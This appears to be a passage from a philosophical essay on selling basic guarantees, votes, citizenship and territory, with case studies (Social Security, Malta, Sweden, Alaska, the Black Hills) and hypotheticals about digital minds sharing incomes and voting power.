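Hardly anyone regards a monthly payment as sacred, so the experiments on taboo trade-offs give little reason to stop people from selling a guaranteed income. A better reason is the philosopher Henry Shue's argument, in *Basic Rights* (1980), that people without guaranteed subsistence cannot properly enjoy any of their other rights. If he is right, someone who sells that guarantee also puts her other rights at risk.

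### Why other rights depend on it

By subsistence Shue means unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care, a list that Nickel quotes in *Poverty and rights*. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. If everyone has a right to one thing, and nobody can enjoy it without enjoying a second thing, then everyone has a right to the second thing too.
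2. Everyone has some rights, such as the right against torture.
3. Nobody can enjoy any right without enjoying subsistence.

Therefore everyone has a right to subsistence.

In Shue's sense, people "enjoy" a right only when their society guarantees it against "standard threats", meaning common and serious dangers that a society can do something about. A man who lives among violent gangs but has not yet been attacked does not enjoy his right against assault, because nothing protects him.

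Shue gives two reasons for the third premise. One is that hunger makes people too weak to use their rights. For example, someone too ill to stand cannot attend a public meeting. The political philosopher Simon Caney replies that this isn't true of every right, since a bedridden person can still enjoy equality before the law.

Shue's other, more persuasive reason is that people who cannot feed themselves have to accept almost any terms from someone who can feed them. He imagines an offer of food in return for a limited amount of non-fatal torture, which a starving person might well accept. *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara, 2021) gives more ordinary examples, such as a person who enters an unwanted marriage to eat, and workers who dare not criticise a company because they could starve if it dismissed them.

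Critics of Shue say that if a state banned such bargains, people would enjoy their right against torture however hungry they were. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford answers that a ban alone would make the starving person worse off, because that person agreed to the torture only to escape something worse. Her real-world example is child labour. Where families have no other income, a ban can leave children hungry or drive them into prostitution. Ashford argues that enforcing a right should not damage the basic interests of the person who holds it, so the state must remove the reason for the bargain by guaranteeing subsistence.

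Shue's claim that every right depends on subsistence is harder to show. The philosopher Thomas Pogge imagines a man whose kidnappers beat and starve him for ransom. Pogge thinks the man still fully enjoys his right to a nationality, because the kidnappers have no interest in it and his country's courts protect it firmly. Yonehara replies that in a country without guarantees of safety and subsistence, traffickers could take the man's papers and sell him abroad, where he could not prove his nationality. But a country that protects nationality as well as Pogge supposes would presumably replace the papers. Shue's claim is probably too strong, but a weaker one is enough for the question of buyouts, because marriage, speech and work are the kinds of things that people trade for food.

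Tomalty's own objection is to the first premise. A right against torture may require only that nobody torture anyone, not that anybody protect people from torturers. Tomalty relies here on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that if a starving woman has a right to help from the whole human race, nobody can say which of its billions of members has failed her. O'Neill therefore doubts that she has a genuine right at all. Tomalty agrees, but thinks the argument still supports a legal right against one's own state, because then it is clear who has to provide the food.

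This criticism makes selling a guaranteed income look more dangerous. The recipient has a claim against a particular government, and the sale releases that government from it. If she later runs out of money, many people may have a duty to help the poor, but none of them owes help to her in particular.

### The money and the guarantee

Shue's argument protects a standing guarantee, a claim on some definite body to make up any shortfall whenever a person cannot support herself, whatever the cause. It does not protect any particular resources, so rice can replace wheat, and a rent allowance can replace a public flat. If another government offered a woman $40,000 a year for life in place of her $20,000, with equally good legal protection, she could accept and lose nothing essential.

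A lump sum of $10 million gives the recipient many more resources but doesn't guarantee her subsistence. Yonehara accepts that people who can meet their own needs may manage without that guarantee. Nobody can starve the recipient into a marriage or a job while she has the money, but she loses that protection if it runs out.

If she kept the $10 million in cash and the cost of living rose by 10% a year, the money would cover 41 years of the guarantee instead of 500, so a woman who sold at 30 would run out at 71. Any sensible investor would do better, but only if her investments kept up with the prices of the things she needed. A guarantee fixed at $20,000 would fare even worse, so the state must raise the payment as prices rise to preserve what it buys today.

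People who lose their savings can usually look for work. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which this might not help, because companies keep producing digital minds until wages fall towards the cost of running one. A human could then have a job and still not earn enough to eat. As digital minds get better at human work, people who have sold the guarantee depend more on never losing the money they received for it.

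### Benefits that nobody can sign away

The United States already forbids people to sell one guarantee, the right to future Social Security payments. Section 207 of the Social Security Act (42 U.S.C. 407), which covers retirement, survivors' and disability benefits, provides that this right "shall not be transferable or assignable" (Social Security Administration, *Assignment*). Creditors cannot seize the payments through the courts, and the right survives bankruptcy. The section dates from 1939, and in 1983 Congress added that no other law may override it without expressly referring to it.

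The Social Security Administration's *Assignment of Benefits* (2014), part of its instructions to staff, lists three exceptions that Congress has made. Courts may take benefits for child support or alimony and for restitution to crime victims, and the tax authorities may take them for unpaid federal taxes. A recipient may also ask the government to withhold income tax from each payment. None of these exceptions lets a company buy someone's pension. The same instructions extend the ban on assignment to Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for elderly and disabled people with little money.

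Recipients may spend their benefits as they like once the money arrives. They can have a bank pay their mortgage or nursing home automatically, provided they can cancel the arrangement at any time. If they cancel, they still owe the debt, but they keep control of how they pay it. But they may not have their benefits paid into an account that requires their lawyer's signature for every withdrawal.

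The law lets people part with each payment after they receive it but forbids them to part with the right to the next one. This is very close to the distinction between resources and the guarantee. A pensioner who gambles away March's payment will be short of money in March but will still receive April's.

The rule protects recipients from buyers and creditors, but not from Congress, which can change the law. It restricts what recipients may do with their benefits but does not set how large the benefits must be, so a guarantee can become worthless even if nobody can sell it.

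### Sharing a basic income with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom's basic-income case shows how this could happen. Suppose a government has 1,000 units of money a year for a basic income, and 100 humans each need 5 units to survive. Each human receives 10 and lives comfortably. If 900 digital minds then join the scheme on equal terms, the same budget is split among 1,000 recipients, and each gets 1 unit, a fifth of what a human needs.

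The stipend would be exactly 5 after the first 100 digital minds, and the 101st would push every human below subsistence, well before the 900th arrived. If one digital mind copied itself and the population doubled every month, there would be 128 after seven months and 1,024 after ten.

Suppose a digital mind needs only half a unit a year. A yearly stipend of 1 unit is then twice what it needs, but the same stipend starves a human. Because equal payments have such unequal effects, the government might decide to ration the money by how much good each unit does. One unit supports a human for 73 days or a digital mind for two years, so if every year of life counts equally, a unit does ten times as much good for a digital mind.

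Humans can end up with less than the 100 of 1,000 units they together received under equal stipends. If digital minds can use extra money to run faster and so get more subjective life, an official who wants the most subjective life per unit will give the digital minds all 1,000 units and the humans none.

If they cannot benefit from more than their upkeep, the humans do better at first. The 900 digital minds cost only 450 units, which leaves 5.5 for each human. But every new copy has a stronger claim to the next half unit than any human has, so the humans' share keeps falling:

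| Number of digital minds | Equal stipend for everyone | Left for each human after the digital minds' upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 10 |
| **100** | 5 | 9.5 |
| **900** | 1 | 5.5 |
| **1,000** | 0.91 | 5 |
| **2,000** | 0.48 | 0 |

Nobody in this example has sold anything, so a law like section 207 would not save the humans. They still have their legal right, but it is to an equal share of a fixed budget. A right to subsistence would require the government to pay each human at least 5 units and each digital mind at least half a unit. With 900 digital minds, that would cost 950 units, which the government can afford. With more than 1,000, the government would have to raise taxes, limit copying or pay someone less than they need to subsist.

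Shulman and Bostrom recognise that limits on copying would violate reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans as they are now. But they imagine people who could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and think that a society of such people would soon restrict births. It might, for example, require parents to deposit enough money for a child's needs before creating it. At a return of 4% above inflation, the deposit for a digital mind that needs half a unit a year would be 12.5 units. Creating 900 of them would require 11,250 units, more than eleven times the government's annual budget. The deposit rule would protect the basic income without treating the new minds as less important than humans. Giving humans a small protected share would also keep them alive.

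Digital minds would need a subsistence guarantee too. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to erase outdated minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A mind that could not pay for its own hardware would be in the position of Shue's starving person, since the hardware's owner could demand almost anything in return for keeping the mind running.

### Letting adults cash out

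A competent adult may understand all this and still want the $10 million. She might have a wealthy family or plan to buy a secure annuity, so she would probably never need the guarantee. Shue's argument is about people whom others can starve into submission, and she is unlikely to become one.

Ashford's principle does not help someone who wants to sell her subsistence guarantee, even though the state would be enforcing her right to subsistence at a loss to her of millions of dollars. She would miss a great opportunity, but she would still have enough to live on, so her basic interests are safe. A ban on torture contracts, by contrast, leaves a starving person without food. The exception is a desperate exchange, such as selling the guarantee to pay for surgery, but free health care would prevent this.

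The cost to other people is a better reason for a ban than protecting the seller, which can be criticised as paternalistic. If a seller loses everything, her neighbours will probably feed her anyway. Suppose 1,000 people sell for $10 million each and 5% of them end up destitute. Supporting those 50 people at $20,000 each would cost $1 million a year. A $25 million fund earning 4% above inflation would cover this indefinitely, and a charge of $25,000 on each sale, or 0.25% of the price, would provide the fund. A tax on sales could therefore apparently deal with most of the cost.

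The calculation assumes that sellers are ruined independently of one another. A financial crash or a sharp rise in food prices could ruin half of them at once, and then the fund would need to be ten times larger. A government can bear that risk better because it can tax. But if it promises to rescue every ruined seller, the sellers have kept the guarantee and sold only the income.

Other people may also depend on the guarantee. If a father sells his guarantee and loses the money while his daughter is still young, she may go hungry because of a contract she had no part in. American law already gives children a special claim, since a court can take Social Security benefits for child support but an ordinary creditor cannot take them. The state could require parents to put money in trust for their children before selling. It would be harder to provide for people who do not yet depend on the seller,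 such as a future husband or a brother who becomes disabled 20 years later.

Another objection is that the seller can never undo the sale. That alone does not justify a ban, since people make many permanent choices, and Satz accepts in *Noxious Markets* that most contracts would fail if a possible bad outcome were enough to release people from them. The state could let sellers buy the guarantee back by returning the $10 million, but those who most needed the guarantee would no longer have the money.

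A buyer could avoid this problem by paying in instalments. If the $10 million earned 4% a year above inflation, the buyer could keep it invested and pay her $400,000 a year for as long as she left her guaranteed income unclaimed. She would have twenty times as much to live on, and if the payments stopped for any reason, she could claim the $20,000 again. This should satisfy a buyer that wants to save the treasury $20,000 a year, but not one that wants to end the state's commitment to her, because the state would still have to support her if the buyer went bankrupt.

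## Political standing: votes and citizenship

A ban on selling votes, unlike a ban on selling a guaranteed income, mainly protects people other than the seller. James Tobin remarked that any good second-year graduate student could prove that trading votes makes both buyers and sellers better off, but the objections to vote trading concern what such a proof would leave out.

### Why a vote is not ordinary property

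Satz argues in *Noxious Markets* that a market in votes would give the rich too much power, because poor citizens would be far more likely to sell. She accepts that redistributing income could reduce this danger. If the power of the rich were her only objection, she would have to allow vote sales among people of equal wealth.

She also denies that a vote is individual property, like a car. On her view, citizens govern themselves together, and the community delegates some of its power to each voter so that officials answer to the people. A voter therefore resembles a trustee, who may decide how to invest a family's money but may not sell the position to a stranger. Satz gives similar grounds for the rule that citizens may not even give their votes away.

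Representatives can also learn from votes which policies citizens think are best for the country. If a mining company buys 10,000 votes, the count shows that the company wanted a mine, but not whether 10,000 people thought the mine was a good idea. Unpaid votes still reveal something about the people who will live with the result, although the information is poor because many voters are selfish or badly informed.

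Secret ballots make vote-buying difficult because a buyer cannot check how a seller voted. Satz sees ballot secrecy partly as a protection for poor people whom others might press to sell their votes. Secrecy does not protect against the $10 million offer, because the citizen gives up voting altogether and the buyer only has to check the electoral register. If 601 citizens oppose a law and 400 support it, a buyer who pays 202 opponents to leave the register wins by 400 votes to 399.

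### A bribe and a tax cut

Sandel asks why it is disreputable to sell a vote to a party boss for $500 but respectable to vote for a candidate who promises a $500 tax cut. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1982. A candidate for county commissioner in Kentucky had promised to lower the office's salary if he won, and his opponent accused him of offering voters money. The court rejected the accusation. Justice William Brennan wrote that a state may forbid buying votes, but that personal benefit is a reputable reason for casting one. Sandel complains that Brennan asserted this distinction without defending it.

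Sandel tries to distinguish promising voters a tax cut from bribing them, but rejects each difference he considers. A tax cut comes from public funds and a bribe from private ones, but winning votes with taxpayers' money seems worse, if anything. Politicians may break their promises, but voters can allow for that by valuing an even chance of $500 at $250. Bribes are usually secret and go only to some people, but an open market in which everyone could sell their vote would remove that objection. He concludes that if democracy exists only to add up people's interests, there is no good reason to forbid vote sales. His own reason for forbidding them is the republican ideal of citizenship.

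He overlooks a difference that can be very large and does not depend on this ideal. A bribe pays for a vote, whereas a tax cut depends on the election result and also goes to people who voted against the winner.

### How sensible sellers can all lose

Suppose 1,001 voters must decide on a policy that would cost each of them $1,000. One of them opposes it but has no idea what the others will do, so she treats their votes as coin flips. Her vote decides the result only if the other 1,000 split evenly, and the probability of that is

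C(1000, 500) / 2^1000 ≈ √(2 / 1000π) ≈ 0.025.

If a voter lets someone else cast her vote for the policy, her expected loss rises by about $25 (0.025 × $1,000), so it is sensible for her to sell the vote for $30.

The buyer needs 501 votes, which cost $15,030. The policy passes, and the voters lose $1,001,000 between them. Each seller is $970 worse off than if the policy had failed, and the 500 people who kept their votes are each $1,000 worse off. Nobody misunderstood the offer or sold because they were desperate, and all the voters may be equally rich. If the policy had an even chance of passing without the market, the expected damage from the market is $500,500, which is still 33 times what the buyer paid.

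The second premise of the argument for buyouts is true of each sale here on its own, but not of all the sales together. If a seller takes everyone else's choices as given, the smallest payment that leaves her no worse off, *w*, is about $25. But 501 voters acting together could have blocked the policy, so as a group they would need $1,000 each to be no worse off.

The result depends on what voters know. If a voter knew that exactly 500 others had sold and that everyone else would vote against the policy, her vote would be decisive and she should demand at least $1,000. But if she only suspects that the buyer is well ahead, she should accept less. Once the buyer holds 100 votes and the other 900 voters are each equally likely to vote either way, her vote has about a 0.0001 probability of deciding the result and is worth about 10 cents to her. Votes are also cheaper in large electorates. With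 1,000,001 voters, the probability of casting the deciding vote before any votes are sold falls to about 0.0008, so a buyer paying $1 a vote could impose losses of $1 billion for about $500,000.

The same figures show how a bribe differs from a promise. Suppose the buyer offers no money for votes but promises every voter $30 if the policy passes:

| Effect of voting for the policy | $30 for her vote | $30 if the policy passes |
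|---|---|---|
| **Expected gain from the money** | $30 | $0.75 |
| **Expected loss from the policy** | $25 | $25 |
| **Sensible choice** | Vote for it | Vote against it |

To win her support with a promise, the buyer would have to offer more than the $1,000 the policy costs her. Even entirely selfish voters therefore have a good reason to forbid bribes and allow promises of tax cuts.

One of Sandel's examples falls between a bribe and a tax cut. Casino promoters in Washington State proposed a ballot measure that would legalise casino gambling and share 10% of the profits among people who had voted in the election. The measure was more like a tax cut, because the money depended on the result and would have gone to voters on both sides.

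### Can regulation rescue a market in votes?

The philosopher Christopher Freiman thinks the case for vote markets is much more reasonable than people assume. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Vote Markets*, he gives four arguments for allowing them:

- Buyers and sellers both expect to benefit.
- Citizens may already use their votes in harmful ways, so they should also be free to sell them.
- A market could take account of how strongly people feel. If 51% of voters barely prefer one candidate and 49% strongly prefer the other, the 49% could buy enough votes to win.
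- Politicians may already attract voters with $1,000 worth of subsidies, so they should be able to offer $1,000 in cash.

The example of the 1,001 voters rebuts the first and last of these arguments, because sales that look good to each seller can harm all the sellers, and a promised subsidy, unlike cash for a vote, depends on the result. The argument from liberty is also weaker than it looks, because a citizen who votes spitefully still has only one vote, whereas a buyer with 501 votes can govern everyone else.

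The argument about strong feelings is more interesting, since ordinary elections count votes equally however much people care. But the price of a vote reflects what the seller thinks one vote can achieve, which may be very little even if she cares a great deal about the result. The buyer in the example would make a profit even if the policy were worth only $20,000 to it. The voters could outbid it if they pooled their money, but each would realise that her own $30 contribution was unlikely to make the difference, a problem that a single rich buyer does not have.

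Freiman replies to Satz that money already distorts elections through donations and advertising. A state that limits campaign spending could also limit how many votes anyone may buy. He answers the republican objection by arguing that if the state may forbid any use of a vote that probably won't serve the common good, it could also make citizens pass an exam before voting. This is a good reply to someone who wants to police voters' motives. It does not answer the comparison with a trustee, who may decide badly in good faith but may not sell the power to decide.

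Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017), in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth*, examine whether regulation could keep the rich from dominating a vote market. They test rules proposed by James Stacey Taylor, who does not support vote markets but thinks they could avoid this problem. Taylor imagines a society of 30 poor people with $10,000 each, 60 middle-class people with $500,000 each and 10 rich people with $100 million each. Each seller receives a price proportional to their wealth ($1, $50 or $10,000), so that poor people have no special reason to sell. Buyers must buy votes in packages of three from poor people, six from middle-class people and one from a rich person, and at least two buyers with equal budgets must compete.

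A package costs $10,303, which is more than a poor person owns. All ten packages cost $103,030, or about 0.1% of one rich person's wealth. Competition between parties may not help much either, since rich donors could fund two rival parties that both serve the rich. A party of the poor could not afford to take part.

In a vote market, the state could cap donations and parties' budgets or pay for the votes that parties buy. But with low caps, few votes would be sold, and fixed prices would reveal little about how strongly people felt. Parties would also spend money on votes they would have won anyway. If the state paid, taxpayers would fund purchases they might oppose. Archer and colleagues conclude that a vote market either lets the rich dominate or loses most of the benefits its defenders claim.

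Archer and Wilson (2014) had already rejected Freiman's defence in *Against Vote Markets*. According to Archer and colleagues, one objection in that paper was that even if the government gave everyone the same sum to spend on votes, poor people would still have more reason to sell theirs.

These criticisms do not address a benevolent buyer. Suppose someone buys 501 votes and uses them only to pass laws that everybody likes. No voter is worse off, and the buyer's wealth has not harmed the poor. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* (2022) argues that the wrong in vote markets is best explained by a duty to relate to one another as equals when making collective decisions. The buyer's neighbours get laws they like, but they do not have an equal part in making them and they depend on the buyer's continuing goodwill.

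### Buying citizenship

A buyer can also gain a vote by paying to join the electorate. Under a scheme that Malta adopted in 2020, a foreigner could become a Maltese citizen, and so a citizen of the European Union, for about €690,000. Applicants contributed €600,000 to the government, rented a home for five years at €16,000 a year and donated €10,000 to charity. They also needed three years of legal residence, or one year if they paid another €150,000. They had to be in Malta only to provide biometric data and take the oath of allegiance. Ordinary applicants had to live there for the whole year before applying and for at least four of the six years before that.

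In *European Commission v Republic of Malta* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Malta's scheme for granting nationality essentially in exchange for fixed payments broke EU law. The court accepted that each member state decides who becomes a citizen, but said it must respect EU law when it does so. In the court's view, nationality rests on a special relationship of solidarity and good faith between a state and its citizens, with rights and duties on both sides. The court held that such a scheme disregards that relationship and commercialises EU citizenship.

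Malta argued that it vetted applicants carefully. The judges answered that the vetting could exclude risky applicants but did not assess whether the others had ties to Malta that justified making them citizens.

Part of this reasoning resembles the corruption argument and has similar weaknesses. Most people become citizens at birth, before they can show solidarity with anyone, and an investor may turn out to be a devoted citizen. The judges' concern about other countries is more persuasive. A new Maltese citizen could live anywhere in the EU and vote there in local and European elections, and the other members had to recognise this status. Malta's authorised agents advertised the right to live in 27 countries, so Malta was charging for access to 26 other countries. This objection does not apply to a country outside such a union that sells its citizenship.

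The Investment Migration Council (2025), an industry body, criticised the ruling as a sign of politicised law and pointed out that the court's adviser, Advocate General Collins, had recommended dismissing the case. Malta complied in July 2025 through the Parliament of Malta's *Maltese Citizenship (Amendment) Act* (2025). The Government of Malta (2025) announced that it had ended the investor programme and strengthened its rules on citizenship by merit, emphasising "added value and job creation". Wealth may therefore still help an applicant who uses it to build a business.

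Malta's scheme for selling citizenship admitted at most 400 investors a year and 1,500 in total, not counting their families, so there was no risk of rich foreigners outvoting the Maltese. Without such a limit, a digital mind with enough money could buy citizenship for a million copies of itself and take over a small country without buying anyone's vote.

### Paying residents to leave

Sweden pays some foreign-born residents to leave. The Straits Times' *As election looms, Sweden's government is paying immigrants to leave* (2026) describes this as part of a tough stance on migration that the right-wing government hoped would help it win re-election that September. As of late August, an adult could receive up to 350,000 kronor (about €32,000), a couple 500,000 and a household 600,000, including 25,000 for each child, according to the Hungarian news site Gondola (*Bombaüzlet*, 2026). Until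 the government expanded the scheme in January, an adult could get only 10,000 kronor.

The offer is mainly for people with residence permits as refugees or under other international protection. They may use the money to settle in their country of origin or another country where they have a right to live, but not elsewhere in the EU, the European Economic Area or Switzerland. By mid-February, 272 people had applied, and a few weeks later about 370 had.

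A payment to people who leave Sweden merely helps them move if they already wanted to go and they keep their claim to live there. If they must give up that claim to get the money, the payment buys out their standing. A useful test is whether someone who regrets leaving could repay the grant and resume her old life. If so, Sweden has in effect lent her the cost of moving; otherwise, she has sold her place there and any prospect of citizenship that came with it.

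The size of the grant is less informative. A grant of 10,000 kronor might cover little more than the journey, while 350,000 could tempt someone who had no plans to go. But a family returning to a country it once fled may need that much for a home and a year without work. The Swedish government says the scheme offers a new start to people who have not managed to integrate, but it also hopes to win votes by being tough on migration, which makes it harder to describe the scheme only as assistance.

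Even if the payment is a buyout, a refugee with a residence permit gives up less than a citizen would, because a citizen has a vote and a permanent right to return. But the payment is more troubling under the reasoning in the Maltese case, that membership should rest on solidarity and mutual duties. By that standard, a refugee who has worked in Sweden for ten years has a much better claim to membership than an investor who visited Malta twice. She may still prefer the money, and stopping her from taking it would not make her more welcome. The greater danger is that officials could start to treat the offer as a reason to give less help to refugees who refuse it.

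### Outvoting humans without buying their votes

A ban on selling votes and citizenship would not be enough to keep humans in control, because digital minds could still become the voting majority that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Suppose a digital citizen lives among the 1,001 human voters and can copy itself for $15. With the $15,030 the buyer spent on votes, it could make 1,002 copies and outvote all the humans combined, even though no human had sold a vote or citizenship.

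Whether this wrongs the humans depends partly on who the new voters are. If they are separate individuals who form their own opinions, the humans still have equal votes and have become a minority, as any group can through births or immigration. They would have a complaint if the majority violated their rights, but not just because they lost elections. But if one mind made the copies to win, it has bought the election by paying for hardware. Satz's point about information also applies, because 1,002 votes from identical copies may reflect only one opinion. Freiman's limit on purchases would not help much, since each copy could buy votes up to the limit.

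Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest that creators might have to share their voting power with their copies. If a mind with one vote made 999 copies, it and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could win an election by copying. Because the rule would apply equally to humans who could duplicate themselves, it would not discriminate against minds that run on computers.

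Dividing one vote among a thousand copies works well for an election held soon after the copying. But after 20 years the copies might have different jobs, friends and political opinions, and each would still have only a thousandth of a vote because of its origin. Human children eventually get a full vote without reducing their parents' share. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle that beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This principle does not strictly require equal votes, but it makes permanent fractions hard to defend.

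A state could let each copy's share of a vote grow to a full vote over 18 years. Nobody could then win next month's election by copying themselves, although there would still eventually be a digital majority. The wait might also be unfair to the copies, because a mind that thought 1,000 times faster than a human would experience 18,000 years before it could vote as an equal.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a copy. If every new design received a full vote, a creator could gain votes by changing each copy slightly. If all artificial minds had to share their creator's vote, those built by a company might have no vote at all, because a company has none to share. Testing whether minds form their opinions independently would be fairer than testing where they came from, but much harder to do.

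Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a digital majority that wants to preserve human rights and privileges. They ask whether engineering minds' preferences to ensure their consent would be objectionable, and compare this with shaping the preferences of human children. Parents try to pass on their values, but they cannot guarantee how their children will vote. If humans could guarantee how digital minds would vote, they would control the election much as a vote buyer does, even if they used that control only to protect themselves.

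A constitution could instead give humans their own chamber of parliament, with the power to block changes to their basic rights. Human votes would then be valuable even in a country with billions of digital citizens. But if the 1,001 humans elected that chamber by majority vote, a buyer could control it by paying 501 of them $30 each. The protection would therefore work only if humans could not sell their votes.

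## Territory

Someone who sells her vote still lives in the same place, under laws the buyer now influences, whereas the islanders leave their territory in exchange for $10 million each. To judge the islanders' sale, we need to know what the buyer gets, because a territory involves at least three things that can be transferred separately.

### Owning land, governing it and living on it

| | Who has it on the island | What a buyer would gain |
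|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Ana and the other landholders | Use of the land, within the law |
| **Jurisdiction** | The island's government | Power to make laws, collect taxes and control the border |
| **Occupancy** | Every resident, including tenants | An empty island, if everyone gives it up |

A Norwegian who buys a house in Spain owns Spanish land but must obey Spanish planning law, so land can change owners without changing jurisdiction. Jurisdiction can also change while ownership stays the same, as in 1997, when Britain handed Hong Kong to China and the residents kept their flats. Occupancy is the right to go on living in a place, whether or not one owns any of it.

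A digital mind that wants cooling water needs only to buy or lease some land. It would want jurisdiction if it feared that the island's parliament might tax it or cut off its power, and it would want the islanders to leave only if there were no room for both. The $10 million offer would buy the land, the jurisdiction and the islanders' departure, which may be much more than the buyer needs.

### What a people can sell

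The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* points out that a state has authority over a place, which makes it more than a membership organisation. Philosophers therefore have to explain what connects a group to one piece of land rather than another.

Anna Stilz's *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) begins with individuals, who make what she calls located life plans. A fisherman's work depends on a particular harbour, for example, and a nurse's life on a particular hospital and circle of friends. In a Carnegie Council interview, Stilz defines occupancy as a right to "permanent residence and use of a place for social, economic and cultural practices". She also thinks people have an interest in living under political institutions they can regard as their own, so a foreign power can wrong them even if it governs well.

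If the right of occupancy belongs to individuals, each islander may give up her own, as emigrants do, but nobody else may do so for her. Heyward (2020) proposes adding a right against "nonspatial removal", which would protect people who stay where they are while the place changes around them. A buyer could violate this right without evicting anyone by purchasing half the homesteads and draining the streams.

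Margaret Moore gives groups a larger role in *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she assigns territorial rights to peoples, defined by a shared political identity rather than a cultural one, and treats these rights as rights of jurisdiction. On this view, 10,000 private contracts could empty the island but not transfer the authority to govern it, because no islander has a share of that authority to sell.

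Moore also recognises individual claims to a place. Her example is a group of Inuit whom officials moved away from their hunting grounds in Labrador. They still had one another, but they could no longer feed themselves as before. She accepts that market value fully compensates the owner of a block of flats, but not someone who has lost a cabin she built herself.

Cara Nine adapts John Locke's theory of property in *Global Justice and Territory* (2012). Locke thought people could acquire land by working on it, provided they left enough and as good for others. Nine argues that a group can acquire a territory by governing it and making it more useful. The same condition limits the group's claim, so a people with plenty of land may have to make room for one that has lost its own.

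All three theories rule out a sale by a government that ignores its people's wishes, but none clearly rules out a sale that the people choose.

### Alaska, and what has changed

Governments once sold territory without asking anyone who lived there. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million, or about two cents an acre. The treaty let Russian subjects go home within three years or stay and become American citizens. It denied citizenship to the "uncivilized native tribes", who made up most of the population and would live under whatever laws the United States chose for them.

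Few diplomats thought it strange that Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867. France had sold Louisiana in 1803, and Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States in 1917 for $25 million in gold. But some leaders of the Tlingit, a people of Alaska's southern coast, complained that the Russians had sold land Russia had never owned. If a sale is acceptable whenever it fits a society's understanding of land, as Walzer's method suggests, we have to ask whose understanding counted in 1867.

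The treaty gave the United States jurisdiction over Alaska but did not settle who owned the land. In 1971, when oil companies wanted to build a pipeline, Congress extinguished the Alaska Natives' remaining land claims in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. The cash payment was more than 130 times what Russia had received for all of Alaska, before adjusting for inflation.

The main legal change since 1867 is the principle of self-determination, which the United Nations Charter recognised in 1945. In *A Market for Sovereignty*, Knop asks how to reconcile a state's older, property-like power to cede territory regardless of its inhabitants' wishes with the popular sovereignty associated with this principle. States can still transfer territory by treaty, but few people would now defend a government that sold a province against its inhabitants' wishes.

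### A market with the residents' consent

In *A Market for Sovereign Control*, the law professors Blocher and Gulati (2017) propose reviving sales of territory, so that a state could pay to take over a region from another state if its residents agreed. They argue that many regions are in the wrong country, in the sense that their people believe they would be safer, happier and wealthier under another government. Those people could emigrate or vote for new leaders, but these remedies are imperfect and often unavailable.

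This differs from the island offer because the residents keep their homes, neighbours and fishing grounds, and only the government changes. Madock's complaint that no payment can replace a homeland therefore hardly applies. The objection to selling political standing applies only if the new government treats the residents as less than full citizens.

Blocher and Gulati (2020), in *Transferable Sovereignty*, find a precedent in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as a private possession with brutal forced labour. An international outcry forced him to sell it to the Belgian state in 1908. Blocher and Gulati point out that an economic transaction ended the abuse, and ask whether oppressed regions should have a right to leave, perhaps at a price, before the oppression becomes genocide. The example supports getting rid of a terrible ruler better than it supports a market,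 because the Congolese had no say in the sale, received none of the money and remained under colonial rule until 1960.

Coyle (2017), in *Friendly and Hostile Deals in the Market for Sovereign Control*, distinguishes friendly deals, to which all affected parties consent, from hostile deals, which someone opposes. The regions that most need to escape will often need a hostile deal, because an oppressive government may refuse to let them go. Gelpern (2017), in *Cinderella Sovereignty*, doubts that there would be a meaningful market, and therefore that it would discipline oppressors. She argues that even a real market could as plausibly weaken governments' incentives to treat people well as strengthen them. For instance, a government that hoped to sell a troublesome province would have little reason to build schools there.

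### The Black Hills

The United States tried to buy the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, from the Sioux before taking them. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie had reserved a large territory for the Sioux that included the hills, and it made any later cession invalid unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and miners arrived in large numbers. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, but the Sioux did not accept.

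War followed in 1876. That summer Congress voted to stop feeding the Sioux, who by then depended on government rations, unless they gave up the hills. Commissioners collected signatures from only about 10% of the men, and in February 1877 Congress took the land anyway. Those who signed were bargaining for food, like the starving person in Shue's example.

The Sioux spent decades in the courts. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million for the value of the land in 1877, plus simple interest at 5% a year. Over 103 years, the interest came to about $88 million, bringing the total to about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

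The tribes refused the money. The government holds it in trust, and by 2011 it had grown to about $1.3 billion. The press has more recently estimated it at about $2 billion. Shared among 100,000 people, that would be $20,000 each, a large sum on reservations that are among the poorest places in the country.

Tribal leaders have said that the hills are sacred, that they were never for sale, and that taking the money would turn a theft into a sale and end the claim to the land. Some also call the award too small, given the amount of gold that companies removed. But in the 1980s many Sioux supported a failed bill by Senator Bill Bradley that would have returned about 1.3 million acres of federal land and left private owners alone. Their support suggests that the dispute was about more than the price. The Sioux do not all agree on refusing the money, however, and in 2009 some members sued, unsuccessfully,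 to have it paid out.

Under the Supreme Court's test, there would have been no taking if Congress had made a good-faith effort to give the Sioux the full value of their land. Congress would merely have changed their property from land into money. That reasoning comes close to writing the second premise of the argument for buyouts into law, and the tribes reject it. They might have less reason to refuse compensation for losing the use of the hills since 1877 if accepting it left their claim to the land open.

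### Greenland

President Donald Trump revived his earlier interest in acquiring Greenland when he returned to office in 2025. Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, has 57,000 people. In a poll that January, 85% of Greenlanders said they did not want to join the United States.

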